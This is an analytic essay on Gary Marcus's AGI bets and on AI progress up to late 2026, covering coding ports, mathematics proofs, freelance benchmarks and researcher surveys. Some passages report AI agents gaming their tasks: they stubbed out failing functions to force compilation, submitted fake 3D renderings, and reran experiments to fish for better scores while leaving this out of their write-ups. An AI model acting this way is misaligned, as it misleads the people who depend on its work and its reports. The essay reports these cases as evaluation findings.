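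### The five tasks offered to Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He named five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
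2. read a novel and reliably answer such questions about it, going beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a non-expert
5. take arbitrary mathematical proofs written in ordinary language and convert them into a form that software can check

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. In June 2024, Marcus added that one system had to do all three, since separate systems would not count as general. Other people joined Marcus's side and raised the stake to $500,000 within about a week, but Musk had not replied by then.

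AI has clearly not managed the cooking. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, September 2026) quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no deployed humanoid robot was close to even 1% as productive as a person. A robot cook would not have to look human, but it would need similar skill with unfamiliar objects.

AI can probably do the novel task. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, judged that AI could perhaps pass it by the end of 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The film task is harder to score because Marcus did not specify the films, the questions or the number of mistakes allowed. Two fair judges could therefore disagree about the same performance.

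AI systems are close to passing the proof task. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, into machine-checkable form. A stronger internal model had found the proof. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Both proofs are much harder than most in the literature. But the task covers "arbitrary" proofs, so a system must still succeed on nearly any paper that a judge might pick.

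How hard it is for AI to convert mathematics proofs into machine-checkable form depends heavily on the pass mark. One version of the challenge on the prediction market Manifold requires AI to convert at least 75% of the proofs posted to a large preprint server in 2029, and traders have given it an 83% chance. The later bet between Marcus and Brundage requires success on all 20 of 20 papers, but only uses papers whose background results already exist in machine-checkable libraries, or nearly so. A system that succeeded on 75% of such papers would have about a 0.3% chance of getting all 20. To have an even chance, it would need to succeed on nearly 97% of them.

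### What the Bun port shows about the coding task

The coding task has the most detailed evidence. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the work and estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The translation cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but other people can check part of the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's statement that the tool now runs on the Rust version.

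Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided up and fixed. They then worked through Bun's existing tests until every one passed. On one operating system, those tests make nearly 1.4 million checks.

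The port is more than 50 times as long as Marcus required, but it does not meet his terms. Marcus specified a description in ordinary language, but Claude had a complete working program to copy and a huge set of tests. Sumner is also an expert, and his interventions mattered. Early on, copies of Claude disrupted each other's work with commands that hid or discarded changes. Later, when Sumner asked the copies to make the code compile, they replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins. A non-expert might not have noticed either problem.

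The code also had bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. The new version is now about 780,000 lines long, or 78 stretches of 10,000 lines. If each regression came from one place, at least 59 of those stretches, about three-quarters, contained none. That is impressive, but it falls short of "reliably" bug-free, and the count leaves out undiscovered bugs and bugs carried over from the old code. Few human teams could meet the literal standard, though.

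This result is little evidence about scaling alone, because Claude worked inside a larger system with a compiler, automated tests and separate reviewers. The compiler and tests are ordinary symbolic software, and they supplied much of the feedback that made the port work.

If the 2029 offer were settled now, AI would probably pass on novels and come close on proofs. Film or code could provide a third success. The Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* has also shown a 96% chance that more than two of the five tasks will be achieved before 2030. Marcus is therefore likely to lose on these tasks, unless his rule about a single system prevents that.

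### The "GPT-10" pledge

Marcus made one prediction about scaling alone. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he pledged to admit publicly that he was wrong if a future GPT-10 that differed from GPT-3 only in size could understand whole novels and films well enough to answer subtle questions about them.

Unlike the offer to Musk, the pledge rules out new components. If Claude or GPT-6 Astra can explain a novel, that weakens Marcus's position on the offer, but he owes nothing on the pledge, because developers have added new kinds of training and tools since GPT-3. This restriction means the pledge may never be tested, since a company that wants the best possible model has little reason to spend a fortune enlarging GPT-3 while leaving out every later improvement.

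### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus agreed on a broader test with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

If p is the probability that AI reaches eight tasks, Brundage breaks even when 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which gives p = 20/22, or about 91%. Taking the bet therefore expressed great confidence on his part but not much on Marcus's, since it favours Marcus at any probability below 91%. Both men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate their own amounts whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake. When the bet was new, forecasters on Metaculus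 gave Brundage a 17% chance.

The judges have wide discretion. They should consider whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The Bun port cost much less than $1 million, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to the coding task.

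Four of the ten tasks come from the offer to Musk, some with extra conditions. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking because they did not want the result to depend on robots. The last column below is a rough estimate, since the judges have not ruled.

| Task | Relevant evidence by December 2026 | Likely ruling today |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | The terms set no questions or error rate | Unclear |
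| Answer questions about a new novel | *2025 in AI predictions* thought AI could perhaps do this by the end of 2025 | Probably yes |
| Write engaging obituaries of New York Times quality with no obvious inventions | Marcus says that AI still makes things up | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | High scores by GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar game-like environments | Probably yes |
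| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | A database can check whether a case exists, but not whether a brief persuades | Unclear |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | The Bun port was far longer, but had an expert, a program to copy and some bugs | Close |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book with little human help | Marcus names such writing as something only the best people can do | Probably no |
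| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay with little human help | The same problem of quality and taste as with books | Probably no |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help | Major proofs, though VentureBeat says that people still set the agenda and supply initial strategies | Arguable |
| Convert proofs into machine-checkable form | GPT-6 Astra's Navier–Stokes work, but no 20-paper result | Close |

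The game result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person. The benchmark closely matches the video-game task, although commercial games can be longer and more complicated. Marcus cited poor scores on an earlier test in the same series when he criticised 4o in 2025.

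In September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He gave no score for each task. His claim is defensible if "solved" means that a system has met every condition in front of the judges, but the bet is about what is feasible, and by that standard zero is too low. The tasks involving novels and games are probably feasible now, and those involving proofs and code are close. He also wrote before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His earlier forecast was more careful. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* scored this as correct.

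The mathematician Daniel Litt raised the concerns that led Marcus and Brundage to soften the proof task. In August 2026, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported that Litt had conceded his own bet about AI and mathematics, accepting that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

Marcus is still more likely to win than Brundage, because Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. If AI fails at both the book and the screenplay, it must succeed at all eight other tasks, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. A win for Brundage would not show that scaling alone was enough, since the terms allow builders to add databases, proof checkers and any other components within the budget.

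## Evidence from the systems built since and from researchers' judgements

AI can do much more than it could in 2022, but the terms of the bets mostly don't cover how this was achieved. Since 2022, developers have enlarged their models, trained them in new ways and combined them with other software, often all at once.

### What developers scaled and what they added

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-3.5 in 2022, the estimate was about 30 seconds. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists later estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, about six hours for GPT-5.2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate therefore rose about 1,440-fold, or more than ten doublings, in about four years.

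Bigger models explain only part of this. OpenAI trained o1 to write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done with GPT-4, so the increase from 4 minutes to 40 reflects that change in training as well as any change in size. Most leading developers no longer publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

The main change in training is reinforcement learning. Gato learned by copying recorded experts, whereas a model in reinforcement learning makes its own attempts at a problem and a program or another model scores them. In the simplest version, each attempt moves the network's parameters θ in this direction:

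(r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x; θ)

Here x is the problem, y is the attempt, r is its score, and b is the average score of the model's attempts at that problem. The last factor is the direction that makes that attempt more probable. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of ten attempts, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then b is 0.2, so each success gets a weight of 0.8 and each failure gets −0.2. If all ten attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and earlier scaling helps provide one.

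Written reasoning lets a model do more computation before it answers. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes thousands of tokens before its answer does far more work on the problem than one that answers immediately. It can also refer back to its earlier steps. In 2022 researchers were already prompting models to reason in writing, but reinforcement learning made models much better at it.

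The other additions are outside the network. With code execution, a model writes a program, ordinary software runs it, and the model reads the result. This makes it trivial to multiply four-digit numbers, which Google's Minerva struggled with in 2022. With an external memory, the model saves notes to a file and reads them after the original text no longer fits in its context. A program often called a harness passes requests and results between the model and these tools, controls which commands the model may run, and can start further copies of the model.

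| Addition | Marcus's 2022 criterion for a paradigm shift | De Freitas's 2022 list |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Unclear, since it changes the training and OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT | Fits "on/offline", if that means learning from live interaction |
| Written reasoning | Probably not a shift, since the same network writes and reads the text | Not named, though it is a way of using more computation |
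| Code execution and other tools | A shift, and of the kind he said would particularly vindicate him | Not named, though he thought networks could handle symbols as tools |
| External memory | A shift, if the system records propositions and looks them up | "Smarter memory" |
| Software that directs agents | A shift, since the model is only one component | Not named |

None of the leading systems of 2026 is simply a larger GPT-3. But the table doesn't show how much each addition contributed, which is harder to determine. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games became nearly perfect when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The model stayed the same, so the gain came from better memory. A much weaker model would presumably gain less, because it would have less useful reasoning to preserve.

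### The dispute over Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the company had included an internal debugging file in a routine update. The leak let outsiders examine the software around one of the most successful language models.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus declared that Claude Code vindicated neurosymbolic AI. He pointed to print.ts, which he describes as a 3,167-line "kernel" with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested IF-THEN rules. He argued that AI's founders would have recognised the approach, and that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. In a post on X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and called the product "categorically *not* a victory for pure LLMs".

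One objection is that almost every large program contains many IF-THEN rules. If those are enough, any app that calls a neural network is neurosymbolic, and calling a system neurosymbolic reveals little about how to build intelligence. The name print.ts also matches a mode in which Claude Code answers one request without its interactive screen, so many of the file's branches probably handle settings and message formats. Claude Code's tools are better evidence for Marcus, because a program that searches files or runs tests gives the model exact information that it could otherwise only approximate.

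Some critics accuse Marcus of quietly replacing a bold claim, that language models are the wrong approach, with a much weaker one. This is only partly fair. He did predict this kind of design, since he said in June 2022 that a language model connected to symbolic tools would count as a paradigm shift. But his tone was different, and a reader of the Alt Intelligence essay would hardly have expected the "biggest advance" of the next four years to have a large language model at its centre.

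Marcus's causal claim is the weakest part of his argument. He doesn't compare Claude Code with the same model in simpler software, or with the same software around an older model. IF-THEN rules and file-search tools existed for decades without producing a program that could turn an ordinary request into working code. The language model made that possible. So the usual reply to Marcus, that scaled models still account for most of what these systems can do, is probably right about the models. It is less well supported about scale, because those models also had years of new kinds of training.

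Marcus has since called the use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years, but he does not think the problem is solved. He calls Claude Code's symbolic part "a mess" and considers hybrids only the starting point of a programme he set out in 2020, which also requires explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

### Gato's successors

In 2023, Google DeepMind adapted Gato's design into RoboCat, which could learn a new task for a robot arm from as few as 100 demonstrations. RoboCat then practised the task, and the researchers added the recordings to the training data for the next version. DeepMind reported that an early version succeeded 36% of the time on unfamiliar tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, and that a later version with more varied training more than doubled that rate. This use of data is close to what de Freitas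 meant by innovative data.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, also from 2023, began as a model trained on images and text from the web. The researchers then trained it to produce robot movements as tokens, much as Gato did. It succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. Gato's results had not shown that learning to caption photographs helps a model control a robot, and RT-2 is better evidence that it does. But RT-2 was also far larger than RT-1, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from web data and how much from size.

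Physical work still lags far behind work on a computer. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" with its latest model, but Rodney Brooks had given a bleak estimate of humanoid robots' productivity only two months earlier.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is one of the best tests of whether AI can do a whole job. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI from 240 real projects by 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and were worth more than $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

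The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July update, gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's November announcement reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This is very fast progress on work that people had paid for, but the agent software had changed as well as the models. By July, it included a second agent that played a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending them back for repairs until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. It completed only 218 of the projects because US export controls interrupted the test, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

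By METR's measure, Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time, yet it scored 4.17% on the index's freelance projects, which had a median length of 11.5 hours. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear goals, while a freelancer may have to make a 3D model that looks right to a client. So the time a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, at least across different kinds of work.

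Some of the failures were also harder to spot than the 2022 errors Marcus collected, which were mostly obvious at a glance. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. The Center for AI Safety also tried using AI judges, which overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a similar test on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the group's scoring guides (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two findings are consistent, because an employee who did two-thirds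 of every task would need a lot of help.

### Mathematics and machine-learning research

In mathematics, AI has done work well beyond that of an ordinary professional. In mid-2025, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Fortune (2026) lists later results, including one from May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In July, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about systems of polynomial equations.

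Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine more of Erdős's problems within days of the first. By August, his *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* discussed ten more open problems that an OpenAI model had solved, several in his own field.

The autumn results were bigger still. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson described OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that if P and NP differ, as most experts believe, then for many optimisation problems no efficient program can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. It was followed in November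 by the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859.

These results count heavily against the idea that large neural networks can only recombine what they have seen. They are weaker evidence on whether AI needs symbolic methods. Lean is symbolic software, and AlphaProof Nexus produced all its proofs in Lean, so Marcus can claim that system as a hybrid. Aaronson mentions the use of Lean as a notable feature of the DeepMind results, which suggests that OpenAI's model had found its disproof in ordinary mathematical prose. If so, the network produced the main idea before any checking took place.

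AI has done much worse at inventing new methods for machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it or had internet access.

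Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if the calculation ignores how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 managed about 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their written reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

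GPT-6 Astra later scored higher, but its training data probably included the paper, and it still did not match the original result. This is one task based on one paper, so it can't show how AI would do across all research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another small study with similar findings. In both of that study's cases, agents did the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected the results.

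The contrast with mathematics probably arises because mathematical results are easier to check. A proof is either right or wrong, and software can often verify it, whereas the results of a training experiment are noisy, expensive to reproduce and easy to misreport. Reinforcement learning works best where scores are reliable and easy to obtain, so it should help much more with proofs than with choosing a promising experiment. This would also explain why AI can prove a famous conjecture and still fail most freelance jobs. If this is right, bigger models will help with open-ended work, but better ways of judging that work may matter more.

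### What remains of the essay's list

Near the end of the 2022 essay, Marcus wrote that Gato did not work like the brain, learn like a child, understand language or align with human values, and that people could not trust it with mission-critical tasks.

The complaint about language now holds up poorly in practice. A system that can turn a long request into working software, or answer questions about a new novel, is building some usable model of what a person means. No test here settles whether that is "real" understanding. The essay's claim that AI could not reason about an arbitrary problem is also much weaker now, although the results on freelance work and research show that the word "arbitrary" still matters.

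The criticism of how models learn still holds. As Pinker pointed out, they need much more language than a child does, and developers have mostly worked around this gap rather than closed it. The gap may not prevent AGI, since Marcus defines AGI by its abilities, but it would matter a great deal for jobs where little data is available.

Trust is the biggest remaining problem. Models that present random variation as a discovery, or hand in fake renderings, are unreliable in a way Marcus would recognise, and their failures also relate to his complaint about human values. But these failures look different from the errors of 2022. DALL-E 2 put the cubes in the wrong place because it could not follow the description, while Sol and Fable 5 understood that their reruns were misleading. Fixing the newer failures probably depends more on what training rewards than on compositionality.

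### What researchers think

The most-cited survey on scaling appears in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This wording is broader than making language models bigger, since current approaches by then included reinforcement learning and written reasoning, but narrower than de Freitas's list, which allowed for new kinds of memory. Someone who expected AGI from a transformer with a much better memory could reasonably have answered either way.

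The survey had 475 respondents; 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% figure covers only those who chose AGI, and they may not be typical of the field.

AAAI also asked a question closer to Marcus's position on symbols, which was what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%. This is hard to interpret as strong support for hybrids because the percentage has no clear meaning. Claude Code, for example, is almost entirely symbolic if measured by lines of hand-written code, but almost entirely a neural network if measured by computation.

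Two people whom de Freitas had praised in his thread also expressed doubts in 2025. One was Ilya Sutskever, whom The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes as saying that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He called the problem very fundamental. His judgement is striking because he did so much to make scaling work. It matches Marcus's diagnosis, though not necessarily Marcus's remedy.

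Sutton rejects that remedy. Although he doubts that language models are the way forward, he told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", as Scientific American reported. Marcus nevertheless cited Sutton's doubts in December 2025 in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, where he wrote that leading researchers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, were finally coming round to his view of scaling.

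In the same essay, Marcus says of the scaling hypothesis, "I said it would never work." That is a stronger claim than he made in May 2022, when he allowed that it might work. He also cites reports that most companies were seeing little return from generative AI. Those reports are poor evidence about the route to AGI, because a company can fail to profit from a very capable system.

Opinions like these are weaker evidence than performance, partly because they become outdated quickly. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI was "about the level of a contest problem". The Algorithmic Bridge points out that this judgement was obsolete by May. Litt follows AI mathematics closely, whereas most of AAAI's respondents had to judge a much vaguer question more than a year earlier. Expert doubts about learning and generalisation still deserve attention, because they concern a specific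 weakness that researchers can test for. But a poll cannot isolate the effect of size any better than the freelance projects can, because the respondents had seen models, training and software change together.

Some informed users now think AGI is close. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", in November 2026. "Jagged" means excellent at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others. Marcus had used the same word in April of that year to complain about AI's unpredictability. He thinks AGI has to be as wide-ranging as human intelligence, so he sees the gaps as a reason not to call a system AGI.
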